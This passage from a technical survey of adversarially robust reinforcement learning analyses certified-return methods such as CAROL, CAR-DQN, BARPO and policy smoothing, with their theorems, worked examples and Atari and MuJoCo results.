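WocaR-RL trains a network to estimate a policy's value under the worst attack, but this estimate has no proven error bound. CAROL (certifiably robust reinforcement learning) instead calculates a lower bound on the return of a simulated rollout. It learns a model of the environment, simulates the policy in this model for several steps, and tracks intervals that contain every state an attacker could cause. The bound is the lowest total reward possible within these intervals.

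Yang and colleagues built CAROL on MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), an algorithm that trains a policy partly on experience from a learned model. CAROL also uses this model to compute the bound. An agent can only try actions in the real environment and observe the results, but the learned model is a neural network, so IBP can propagate intervals through it as it does through the policy.

### One rollout with intervals

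The calculation starts from a single known state and repeats the same operations at every step:

1. Widen the box of possible true states by $\epsilon$ in each direction. This gives the box of possible observations.
2. Push the observations through the policy to get a box of actions.
3. Push the actions and the original, unwidened box of true states through the model. This gives a box of next states and an interval of rewards.
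4. Widen both results by $\varepsilon_E$, an allowance for errors in the model, and add the reward interval to the running total.

The model receives the unwidened box because an observation error doesn't move the robot. After $T$ steps, the lower end of the total reward is the worst reward for that rollout. CAROL averages this number over $N$ rollouts from random starting states, and Yang and colleagues call the average the worst-case accumulative reward (WCAR).

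The two-step example from the first section shows what happens to random noise. There the policy copies its observation, the reward is $s+a$, and the next state is $s+a+e$, where $e$ is noise with mean zero. With observation errors $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ of up to 0.5 either way, the return is

$$6+3\delta_0+\delta_1+2e.$$

The first error counts three times as much as the second because it also changes the second state. For a fixed draw of the noise, the return therefore lies between $4+2e$ and $8+2e$. The noise averages to zero, so the expected return is 6 without an attack and the certified range is $[4,8]$. Particular attacks give expected returns within this range, such as 5.9 for errors of 0.1 and −0.4, and 5.1 for errors of −0.2 and −0.3.

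CAROL treats noise the same way for neural networks. It draws the noise first, then computes the bound for that draw, so the noise shifts the whole box without changing its width. This works only if the size of the noise doesn't depend on the state or the action. Drawing the noise first also makes the bound slightly pessimistic, because the minimum for each draw covers even an attacker who knows all the future noise.

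### Penalising the gap

During training, CAROL compares two simulated returns from the same starting state. $R_o$ is the return without perturbations and $R_{\min}$ is the lower bound. The robustness loss is the gap between them,

$$L_{\text{sym}}=R_o-R_{\min},$$

and the aim is to minimise MBPO's ordinary policy loss while keeping this gap below a chosen threshold $\Delta$. CAROL does this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight that training adjusts along with the policy. The policy minimises

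$$L_{\text{normal}}+\lambda\,(L_{\text{sym}}-\Delta),$$

and after each update $\lambda$ changes in proportion to $L_{\text{sym}}-\Delta$, though never below zero. If the gap is too large, the penalty keeps growing until the policy responds. Once the gap is below $\Delta$, the penalty fades and the policy can concentrate on reward. Yang and colleagues prove that if any policy can satisfy the constraint, an exact solution of this problem satisfies it with the lowest possible ordinary loss. Gradient descent on a neural network may not find the exact solution.

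The threshold limits how much reward an attacker can remove, but not how much the agent is sure to keep. Suppose the policy in the two-step example may choose $a=ks$ for any $k$ between 0 and 1. Its clean return is $k^2+3k+2$, and an attacker can remove at most $(k^2+3k)/2$. At $k=1$, the clean return is 6 and an attacker can remove 2, so the guaranteed return is 4. If $\Delta=1$, the best allowed policy has $k\approx0.56$, with a clean return of 4 and a guaranteed return of 3. At $k=0$, the agent ignores its observations, so an attacker can remove nothing, but the return is 2. In this example, a stricter threshold always lowers the guaranteed return. A user who cares about the worst case would do better to maximise $R_{\min}$ directly.

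The version that Yang and colleagues tested also differs greatly from the general method. In all of their experiments, the training rollouts lasted one step, so the loss penalised how much one wrong observation could reduce the next reward. They used the multi-step calculation only to certify the finished policies.

One-step training brings back the ledge problem. Suppose a perturbation can change the robot's move on the ledge B but not at the starting point A. A one-step rollout from A has no gap, because stepping onto the ledge earns 0 with or without the perturbation. A two-step rollout from A has a clean return of 1 and a worst return of −1, a gap of 2 that the robot can avoid by staying at A for the safe 0.5. One-step training still penalises the gap at B and may make the move there more stable. But if it can't, the robustness loss gives the robot no reason to stay off the ledge.

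### Theorem 1

Let $R$ be the policy's expected return over $T$ steps in the real environment under the strongest allowed attacker. Let $R^\#$ be the lower bound from a single simulated rollout and $\hat R^\#$ the average over $N$ rollouts, which is the WCAR. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R\ \ge\ \hat R^\#-\frac{1}{\sqrt\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}[R^\#]}{N}}-\left(1-(1-\delta_E)^T\right)C.$$

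The square-root term accounts for sampling error, since a limited number of rollouts may happen to start from favourable states. It comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance but is often loose. With 25 rollouts, it subtracts about 0.9 standard deviations of $R^\#$ at 95% confidence and two at 99%.

The last term covers the model. At each step, the model's error stays within the allowance $\varepsilon_E$ with probability at least $1-\delta_E$. For $\delta_E=0.1$, the value in the experiments, the guaranteed chance that all steps stay within the allowance is only 35% after 10 steps and 12% after 20. The constant $C$ limits how wrong the bound can be in the remaining cases:

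$$C=L_r(1+L_\pi)\,d_E\,\frac{q^T+(1-q)T-1}{(1-q)^2},\qquad q=L_E L_\pi.$$

Here $d_E$ is the largest error the model can make anywhere. $L_r$, $L_\pi$ and $L_E$ are Lipschitz constants, which limit how much the outputs of the reward, the policy and the model can change when their inputs change. If $q$ is above 1, errors grow exponentially with the number of steps. For $q=1.5$, the fraction in $C$ is about 207 at 10 steps and 13,257 at 20.

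The printed value of $q$ appears to be too small. It is supposed to bound how much a deviation in the state can grow in one step, but it counts only the deviation's effect through the action. A policy that always takes the same action has $L_\pi=0$ and therefore $q=0$, which would mean that any deviation disappears after one step. Because the next state also depends directly on the current one, the factor should be $L_E(1+L_\pi)$. This correction makes $C$ larger but does not change the form of the theorem.

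The theorem assumes that the noise in the environment and in the model is Gaussian, independent across coordinates and equally large in every state. It also assumes that the reward, the policy and the model have finite Lipschitz constants and that the attacker can leave an observation unchanged. Yang and colleagues also prove a version for discrete states and actions in a deterministic environment, in which $C$ is $T$ times the difference between the highest and lowest reward. With $\delta_E=0.1$ and $T=10$, that version subtracts 65% of the largest possible difference between two returns.

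The assumption about the model's error is the hardest to check, because it has to hold for every state and action. Yang and colleagues estimated $\varepsilon_E$ from states that a collection of random policies visited. An attacked agent may reach states that none of these policies visited, where the model could be much less accurate. The certificates they report are also just $\hat R^\#$, which includes the allowance $\varepsilon_E$ but subtracts neither of the theorem's two corrections. These certificates bound the return in the learned model with a margin for error, and they show less about the real environment than the theorem would if all its terms were known.

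### Why the intervals widen

Part of the widening would remain even with a tighter method, because an attacker can actually cause it. In the two-step example, the policy $a=s$ doubles any deviation in the state, and each new observation can add another 0.5. An attacker can therefore push the state to the limits of its interval, whose radius is 0.5 after one step, 1.5 after two and 511.5 after ten.

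The rest comes from the intervals themselves. Suppose the policy is $a=-0.5s$ instead, which pulls the state back towards zero. The next state is then $0.5s-0.5\delta$, where $\delta$ is the observation error, and the true radius never exceeds 0.5. But IBP treats the state and the action as separate intervals, so it allows the highest state to be paired with the action that the policy would choose in the lowest state. The radius $r$ grows to $1.5r+0.25$ at each step and reaches 28.3 after ten steps, more than 50 times its true size. This is a serious problem for robot control, because a good controller corrects deviations, and intervals don't record which correction belongs to which deviation.

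Boxes also fit some sets badly. If a system rotates a square of possible states by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result is about 1.41 times as wide. After eight rotations, the true square is back where it started, but a box redrawn at every step is 16 times as wide. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) calls this the wrapping effect and reduces it by splitting the starting set into smaller boxes. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) instead keeps the equations for all time steps together and computes a box only for the step of interest. This takes more computation as the number of steps grows, and *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) names scalability as the key challenge for such methods.

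For certification, Yang and colleagues replaced IBP with CROWN, which bounds a network's output between two linear functions of its input, much like Everett and colleagues' sloping lines. Its bounds are tighter than IBP's but still approximate. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that linear bounds on a policy and its environment become more conservative as the horizon grows.

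### Certificates on four robots

Yang and colleagues trained CAROL with a radius of 0.075 on Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.05 on Walker2d and Ant. They then computed the certificates for a radius of 1/255, or about 0.004, which is 13 to 19 times smaller than the training radii. They explained that errors accumulate over long rollouts and make tight certification difficult. No certificate in the experiments covers several steps at the training radius.

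Even at 1/255, CAROL no longer had a good certified reward on Ant when the horizon reached 10 steps, or on HalfCheetah when it reached 20. Episodes on these robots normally last up to 1,000 steps, so the useful certificates cover only the first one or two percent of an episode. But the theorem itself allows any finite horizon, and Yang and colleagues describe CAROL as the first method to guarantee robustness at the level of whole episodes for continuous states and actions.

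Within these limits, CAROL's training improved the certified rewards. When Yang and colleagues certified each policy with the model trained alongside it, CAROL had higher certified rewards than MBPO without the robustness loss. SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO don't learn a model, so the researchers also trained five models on data from random policies and certified every method with those. CAROL's bounds were slightly lower than with its own model but consistently higher than those of MBPO, SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO.

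The separate models make the comparison fairer, since no method benefits from a model that suits its policy. But random policies rarely make a robot run, so these models may be inaccurate in the states that a trained agent visits. The ranking doesn't depend on the allowance for model error, though. When the calculation assumed a perfect model, all the bounds rose, and those for Walker2d stayed reasonable over longer horizons, but CAROL still led.

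The result is also more surprising because CAROL, like its rivals, trained on one-step bounds. RADIAL-PPO bounds the policy's loss and SA-PPO limits changes in its actions, whereas CAROL bounds the reward that follows from the policy's actions. Reducing the possible loss of reward at each step seems to have made its policies easier to certify over several steps. The experiments can't show how much more a longer training rollout would help.

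To check how tight the bounds were, Yang and colleagues compared some of them with the agent's reward under the MAD attack from the same starting states. The bounds always stayed below the attacked reward, as they should, and the gap grew with the horizon. This test can't show whether the gap grew because the bounds became looser or because MAD fell further short of the worst attack.

### Reward under the MAD attack

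A separate test runs full episodes under attack and involves no certificate. The table gives mean rewards over 100 episodes, first without an attack and then under MAD at the training radius.

| Robot and radius | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |
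| HalfCheetah, 0.075 | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Ant, 0.05 | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |

CAROL's clearest gain is over MBPO on Ant, where the attack removed 90% of MBPO's reward and 6% of CAROL's. CAROL had the highest reward under attack on Ant and HalfCheetah, but its lead over SA-PPO on Ant was only 35 points, with standard deviations above 100 for both. On HalfCheetah, CAROL lost about a third of its reward under attack, while the two PPO methods lost little or nothing. CAROL still did better than they did because its unperturbed reward was much higher. Some of that advantage probably came from MBPO, which earned more than twice as much as either PPO method without perturbations. CAROL's unperturbed reward on HalfCheetah also had a standard deviation of 2,402, so its performance was very uneven.

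The baselines may have been weaker than they could be. On Walker2d, RADIAL-PPO scored 3,023 under MAD here, but Liang and colleagues measured 4,494 for it with the same attack and radius, well above CAROL's 3,774. MAD was also the only attack tested. SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO lost far more reward to attackers that plan ahead than to MAD, and CAROL might too.

CAROL computes its ordinary policy loss on rollouts from the learned model. An ablation called CAROL-SS uses data from the real environment instead. CAROL reached similar or better natural rewards than CAROL-SS with far fewer training steps (900,000 versus 5 million on Ant). Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to consistency between CAROL's two losses, which both use the same learned model.

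### Training on longer rollouts

Later methods show what training on several steps can achieve, but they bound the states a system can reach or check its safety instead of training on a multi-step bound on the return.

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) has the certificates closest to CAROL's. Its method also trains one step at a time, passing the whole set of possible observations through the policy and penalising the width of the resulting set of actions. It uses zonotopes instead of boxes. Zonotopes are shapes that record how several coordinates vary together. After training, Wendl and colleagues compute the states the system can reach over many steps and use them to bound the total reward. In their tasks, the reward is minus the weighted distance from a target, so the worst reward at each step comes from the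 point of the reachable set furthest from the target.

On a pendulum, a simple quadrotor and a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues could verify these agents for observation errors up to nine times larger than for agents trained with other methods. Training on concrete attacks, including MAD, did not improve the certified reward over ordinary training, which supports CAROL's choice to train on sets of observations rather than single attacks. But their certificates require the system's equations of motion, and they consider provable return bounds on MuJoCo robots currently out of reach. CAROL reports numbers for these robots only because it replaces the simulator with a neural network.

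Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, put the multi-step calculation into the training loss. They used CROWN to bound the positions of simulated vehicles over 20 to 40 steps and trained the policy to move the whole set of positions to a goal and away from obstacles. One part of the loss penalised the volume of the sets. Two policies trained with weights of 4 and 0.05 on this part drove almost identically, but the CROWN bounds were much tighter for the policy with the larger weight. As in classifier training, a network can therefore adapt so that a fast method gives fairly tight bounds, even over many steps. The task was easier than CAROL's in one respect, because only the starting state was uncertain and there were no new observation errors at later steps.

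Long rollouts also make training unstable, because the reachable sets are very large before the network has adapted. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) therefore starts with one step and gradually lengthens the rollout. It penalises the total width of the reachable sets and keeps linear relations between the variables from one step to the next. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) also extends the horizon step by step, and returns to states from earlier phases to keep the controller safe at every earlier step.

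The advantage over plain intervals can be large. In a quadrotor test over a horizon of 10, Shen and Chou found that an existing interval tool returned infinitely large sets in up to 95% of cases, while their method gave much tighter sets in a similar time. Their bounds also worsened on rollouts up to five times longer than those in their main tests. For a trained quadrotor controller, 42% of these longer rollouts were unstable, with sets that could grow to infinite size. Splitting the starting set into smaller parts reduced this to 24%.

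## CAR-DQN: training on the worst-case Bellman error

WocaR-RL teaches an agent pessimistic values because an attack may continue at every later step. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that this pessimism is usually unnecessary. They think that in most tasks the policy that earns the most without an attack is also the best under attack, and that ordinary agents fail because they misestimate its values in small regions. Their method, CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust deep Q-network), keeps DQN's ordinary target and trains the network to match it at every observation within the radius.

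### When the best policy is also robust

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the Q-value of an action if the agent follows the best possible policy afterwards. The argument rests on a consistency assumption, which requires the best action to be the same at every state within the radius:

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ and every } \hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)$$

If this holds, an agent that follows $Q^*$ takes the same actions with or without an attack, so attacks do not lower its value. No other policy can do better under attack, because the attacker can choose to change nothing, and then no policy can exceed the best unattacked value.

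The assumption fails in one of the team's own example environments. An agent stands on a line at a position $s$ between −1 and 1. A step to the right earns $s$ and a step to the left earns $-s$, so the best policy walks away from zero towards the nearer end. Suppose each step has length 0.05 and $\epsilon=0.05$. Without an attack, an agent that starts at 0.025 reaches the right end in 20 steps and earns 1 per step from then on. But an attacker can report 0.025 as −0.025. The agent then steps left, earns −0.025 and arrives at −0.025. There the attacker reports 0.025, so the agent steps back to 0.025, and the cycle can repeat forever. A policy that always steps right would escape, so the best policy without an attack is not the best one under attack. The assumption also fails in the grid world that Zhang and colleagues built in 2021, where exact values led an attacked agent into a trap.

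Li and colleagues prove that the assumption can fail only within $\epsilon$ of a state where two actions tie for best or where $Q^*$ jumps. They estimate the volume of these exceptional regions at around $\epsilon^d$ for states with $d$ coordinates, which is negligible for images. But this estimate is right only when the ties and jumps occur at isolated points. If $Q^*$ is continuous and different actions are best in different regions, the ties form a boundary between those regions, and the volume within $\epsilon$ of it shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$. Even a small exceptional region can be very harmful. In the example, it covers 5% of the line, but an attacker can hold the agent there indefinitely.

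The assumption is more plausible for Atari than for robots. If any two game images that need different actions differ by more than $2\epsilon$ in at least one pixel, no perturbed image could have come from both, so a policy can respond correctly to every perturbed image. At $\epsilon=1/255$, a ball that moves by one pixel usually changes some pixel values by much more than $2\epsilon$. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so some states that are close together probably need different actions.

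### Average and maximum error

If the best policy is robust, why is an ordinary DQN agent so easy to attack? The answer that Li and colleagues give concerns how training measures error. The Bellman operator turns one set of Q-values into the targets that DQN would compute from them:

$$(\mathcal T Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\left[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

The Bellman error at $(s,a)$ is $|\mathcal TQ(s,a)-Q(s,a)|$, and it is zero everywhere only for $Q^*$. A norm combines the errors at all states and actions into one number. Two of them matter most here:

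$$\lVert f\rVert_1=\int\sum_a|f(s,a)|\,ds,\qquad \lVert f\rVert_\infty=\sup_{s,a}|f(s,a)|$$

The first is an average error, up to a constant factor, and the second is the maximum error, ignoring sets of states with zero volume. DQN minimises an average over the states it visits.

A tiny average error can leave an agent open to attack everywhere on the line from the example. With $\gamma=0.9$, no Q-value exceeds 10. Suppose the network outputs $Q^*$ exactly, except in 50 strips, each 0.000016 wide and spaced 0.04 apart, where it underestimates the better action by 25. The average error for each action is then only 0.005. The strips cover 0.04% of the line, so an unattacked agent almost never stands in one and plays nearly perfectly. But every position lies within 0.05 of a strip on its own side of zero, so an attacker can always report a position inside that strip and make the agent step the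 wrong way.

A small maximum error rules this out. If no Q-value is wrong by more than 0.01, the ranking of two actions can change only where their true values differ by at most 0.02. On this line the values differ by more than $2|s|$, so the agent can prefer the wrong action only within 0.01 of zero, and an attacker can cause a wrong step only within 0.06 of zero. Most of that region would be open to attack even with exact values, because the consistency assumption fails there.

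Since $Q^*$ is unknown, training can reduce the Bellman error but cannot measure the distance to $Q^*$. For the maximum norm, the first controls the second:

$$\lVert Q-Q^*\rVert_\infty\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\lVert\mathcal TQ-Q\rVert_\infty$$

This follows because $\mathcal T$ is a contraction. For $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 100, so Q-values can still be wrong by up to 1 when the maximum Bellman error is 0.01. Li and colleagues construct a task in which a small average Bellman error does not ensure a small maximum distance.

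The theory is harder to apply to real training, which only covers states that the agent visits. Li and colleagues therefore multiply each error by the visit frequency, and the guarantee weakens as the least-visited state becomes rarer. They assume that random exploration keeps every frequency above zero, but exploration only makes the agent try every action in the states it reaches and doesn't take it to every state. They also prove that the guarantee can fail completely, whichever norm training uses, if the agent visits only a set of separate points.

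### The CAR-DQN loss

For each recorded transition $i$ in a batch, with state $s_i$ and action $a_i$, CAR-DQN takes DQN's ordinary target $y_i$ and computes the largest error that a perturbation could cause:

$$f_i=\max_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s_i)}\left|y_i-Q(\hat s,a_i)\right|$$

Computing the exact Bellman error at $\hat s$ requires the reward and next state that would follow if $\hat s$ were the true state. Only the reward and next state that follow from $s_i$ are available, so the loss uses the target computed from those. Li and colleagues show that the resulting difference is at most a constant times $\epsilon$ in environments where rewards and transitions change smoothly. This target also suits the attack setting, because an attacked agent is still acting in $s_i$, whatever it observes.

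A strict maximum would use only one transition from each batch. The loss instead gives larger errors more weight:

$$L=\sum_i\alpha_i f_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{f_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/\lambda}}$$

For errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 and $\lambda=1$, the weights are about 0.22, 0.24 and 0.54, and the loss is 0.61. The loss approaches the largest error, 1.0, as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and the average error, 0.43, as $\lambda$ grows. In practice, a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, replaces the absolute value.

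CAR-DQN has two ways to find the inner maximum $f_i$. One version uses IBP, which gives a sound upper bound:

$$f_i\le\max\left\{|y_i-\underline Q(s_i,a_i)|,\;|y_i-\overline Q(s_i,a_i)|\right\}$$

The other uses PGD to search for a damaging observation and may miss the worst one. For Q(left) in the example network, with a target of 1, the true worst error is 0.2 and IBP gives 0.35. A PGD search that starts at the clean observation $x=1$ finds 0.2, but one that starts below $x=0.95$ moves the wrong way and finds only 0.05.

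The IBP version closely resembles the strict-bound loss that performed poorly in RADIAL-DQN, and it also penalises changes that don't alter the action. CAR-DQN adds the batch weights and drops both the separate nominal loss and the terms for actions the agent did not take.

### Results on Atari

Li and colleagues started from the same standard agents and followed the same training schedule as Oikarinen and colleagues. The table gives mean rewards over 50 episodes without an attack, under 10-step PGD at 1/255 and under PGD at 5/255.

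| Game | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN | CAR-DQN, PGD | CAR-DQN, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 / 20.6 | 21.0 / 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.1 / 33.3 / 29.0 | 30.8 / 31.0 / 29.0 | 34.0 / 33.7 / 3.8 | 33.2 / 33.2 / 27.6 |
| BankHeist | 1,342 / 1,342 / 1,093 | 1,315 / 1,312 / 1,094 | 1,307 / 1,243 / 83 | 1,350 / 1,348 / 1,191 |
| RoadRunner | 46,224 / 45,990 / 23,248 | 43,686 / 45,636 / 6,538 | 49,700 / 43,286 / 2,574 | 49,398 / 49,456 / 15,592 |

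At the training radius, the IBP version clearly outperformed RADIAL-DQN only on RoadRunner and roughly matched it on the other games. The PGD version also did well at 1/255 but collapsed at 5/255, and bounds certified none of its actions on any game. For the IBP version, bounds certified between 97% and 99% of actions on three games. On RoadRunner, where it earned more reward than RADIAL-DQN, they certified only 76%, compared with 99.4% for RADIAL-DQN.

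When both methods were trained at a radius of 1/255, RADIAL-DQN also withstood larger attacks on RoadRunner better. But when both were trained and attacked at 5/255, CAR-DQN scored higher under PGD (39,235 against 34,826), and its natural reward was also higher (42,545 against 35,160).

The ablations on RoadRunner separate the effect of perturbed observations from that of the maximum norm.

| Training error | No attack | PGD at 1/255 |
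|---|---|---|
| Clean observations, average error | 43,795 | 0 |
| Worst perturbation, average over the batch | 40,890 | 36,760 |
| Worst perturbation, weighted with λ = 1 | 49,500 | 48,230 |
| Worst perturbation, largest error in the batch only | 25,160 | 24,540 |

Most of the robustness came from the search over perturbed observations, which helps even when the loss averages the results. The weights improved it further. Using only the largest error, which is closest to the maximum norm in the theory, gave the lowest natural reward, probably because it ignores most of each batch. Scores were similar for all $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 10. Averaging over the batch also did far better than RADIAL's strict bound, which had scored 4,240 at the same radius, so the new weights alone do not explain why CAR-DQN succeeds with a similar bound.

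During training, rewards with and without PGD attacks stayed close on all four games and across five random seeds. Li and colleagues take this as support for the consistency assumption. The results do show that an agent can be both successful and stable at a perturbation size of 1/255, but the attacks used, PGD and MinBest, choose each perturbation without considering its effect on later steps.

### From Q-values to policies

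*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to methods that train a policy directly. It also replaces the consistency assumption with a limit on the attacker, who may use only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. The best policy is then robust in every environment, but a real attacker has no reason to respect the limit. In the line example, the limit would rule out exactly the reports that trap the agent.

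The extension treats each policy update as an attempt to copy an improved policy $\varphi$, which gives more probability to actions with a high advantage. At each state, the KL divergence measures how far the new policy $\pi$ lies from $\varphi$. The "infinity measurement error" is the largest of these divergences after each one is multiplied by the state's visit frequency $\mu(s)$:

$$\mathcal D_\infty=\sup_s\ \mu(s)\,D_{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\varphi(\cdot\mid s)\right)$$

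PPO reduces the average divergence instead. As with Q-values, a policy can have a tiny average divergence and still choose a wrong action somewhere near every state. If the largest weighted divergence is at most $\delta$, the preferred action can change only where two action probabilities under $\varphi$ differ by at most $2\sqrt{2\delta/\mu(s)}$. For $\delta=0.0001$, this threshold is about 0.03 where $\mu(s)=1$ and 0.28 where $\mu(s)=0.01$, so the guarantee is much weaker in rarely visited states. The theorem also requires $\varphi$ to prefer the truly best action in every state, which is unlikely early in training.

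The resulting method, CAR-PPO, uses PPO's clipped loss at the worst perturbed observation, together with a bonus for varied actions. RADIAL-PPO bounds the same clipped loss. CAR-PPO also adds batch weights like those of CAR-DQN, but here they make the agent learn more from actions that turned out badly than from actions that turned out well. A large Bellman error always means that a Q-value misses its target, whereas a large PPO loss may only mean that the recorded action turned out badly. For example, with an unchanged policy, equal bonuses and $\lambda=1$, samples with advantages of 1 and −1 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88, even without a perturbation.

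### Why training against the strongest attacker can fail

In practice, training against the strongest attacker greatly reduces natural reward, even though it shouldn't if the same policy is best with and without an attack. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, December 2025) offers a possible explanation. It compares standard policy optimisation, which maximises the ordinary value, with adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO), which maximises the value under the strongest attacker. Both have the same best policy under the limit on the attacker from the earlier 2025 work. But gradient methods only find stationary policies, which no small change improves, and these can be far from the best.

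The strongest attacker barely lowers the value of a robust policy but greatly lowers that of a vulnerable one. Training against this attacker can therefore get stuck at a robust policy with low value. To reach a better robust policy, the learner would have to pass through vulnerable policies with even lower value under attack, but gradient steps move toward higher value. In a task with two states and two actions, training got stuck this way from about a third of starting policies.

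The proposed remedy, BARPO (bilevel ARPO), trains against a weaker attacker, essentially the MAD attack, which maximises the KL divergence between clean and perturbed actions instead of minimising future reward. A theorem links the two goals by showing that, for small perturbations, a gradient-based attack on the value lowers the agent's value by at least an amount proportional to the KL divergence it causes. The theorem does not show that the perturbation with the largest divergence is close to the most harmful one. The practical version, BAR-PPO, adds the ordinary PPO loss. It finds perturbations with a noisy gradient search, so it uses no sound bounds and provides no certificates.

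Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and reported the median performance. The table gives mean natural reward over 50 episodes and the lowest mean reward under six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Robot and radius | Plain PPO | ARPO | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
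| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

ARPO's natural reward was 32% to 72% lower than plain PPO's. BAR-PPO recovered most or all of the difference, and its worst rewards were higher than those of ARPO and the retrained RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO agents.

The ordinary PPO loss explains only part of the improvement. Without it, BARPO still had 75% to 156% more natural reward than ARPO, and its worst reward was 4% higher on Hopper and 61% to 209% higher on the other robots. Adding the same loss to ARPO brought its natural reward close to BAR-PPO's, but BAR-PPO's worst reward was still 8% to 193% higher. These comparisons support the diagnosis because ARPO trains for reward under the strongest attacker. If it had found the best policy for that goal, training against a weaker attacker could not have produced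 better worst-case results.

Some tension between natural reward and robustness remains, however. Adding the ordinary loss to BARPO raised natural reward but lowered the worst reward on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. BAR-PPO also lost between 34% and 64% of its natural reward under the most damaging attack. Training may have missed the best policy, or these radii may be large enough that the best action changes within them, but the experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

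## CAMP and risk-averse training: raising return bounds computed with random noise

CAROL's intervals widen at every step, so its certificates are useful only for short rollouts. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by computing a bound from the returns of thousands of episodes in which the agent adds random noise to each observation before it acts. The calculation needs only these returns, so it works for any network and for episodes of hundreds of steps. But the guarantee applies only to the noisy agent, and it holds with a stated confidence rather than with certainty.

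### From noisy episodes to a bound

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved the central result. At every step, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate of its observation. An attacker may also add a perturbation $\delta_t$, within a budget $B$ for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert\delta_t\rVert_2^2}\le B$$

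Suppose that an event, such as a return of at least 100, has probability $p$ without an attack. Under any attack within the budget, its probability is still at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The noise makes a small shift hard to distinguish from chance. If most noisy observations could have occurred with or without the attack, a common outcome cannot suddenly become rare.

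The difficult part of the proof is handling attackers who adapt. The agent's actions reveal something about the noise it has just seen, which an attacker can use to choose the next perturbation. The standard proof for image classifiers doesn't allow for this. Kumar and colleagues showed that the formula still holds, and that no better one is possible without further assumptions about the game. The worst case over all games and policies is an attacker who spends the whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation.

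To bound the expected return, the method applies the formula to every possible return threshold and adds up the results. For example, suppose an agent earns 0, 100 or 200 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Budget B | Return of at least 100 | Return of 200 | Bound on expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 150 |
| σ/2 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 119 |
| σ | 0.61 | 0.23 | 84 |
| 2σ | 0.24 | 0.04 | 28 |

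In practice, the probabilities are estimated from sampled episodes, so the method first lowers them to allow for sampling error. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence. With these settings, their general method subtracts about 0.014 from each probability.

If the returns follow a normal distribution, the bound is the mean return minus $B/\sigma$ standard deviations. Training can raise this bound by increasing the mean return under noise or by making the returns less variable. Increasing $\sigma$ also reduces $B/\sigma$ for a given budget $B$, but the agent then acts on noisier observations and usually gets a lower return.

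Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and on a version of Pong that ends after one point. The guaranteed average rewards were higher than those of undefended agents under an actual attack. The certificates were useless on full games of Pong. The proof has to allow for games in which one early perturbation ruins all later rewards, even though each point in Pong is nearly a fresh start. An attacker needs a larger budget to disrupt more points, but the agent cannot tolerate more noise in a longer game.

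### CROP and budgets for each step

Most attacks in the earlier experiments had a separate limit for each step. If each perturbation can have size $\epsilon$, the total over $H$ steps can reach $\epsilon\sqrt H$. A limit of $\sigma/10$ per step therefore allows a total of $\sigma$ over 100 steps and about $3.2\sigma$ over 1,000. A budget for the whole episode instead lets the attacker use all of it at a critical moment, such as when the ball reaches the paddle.

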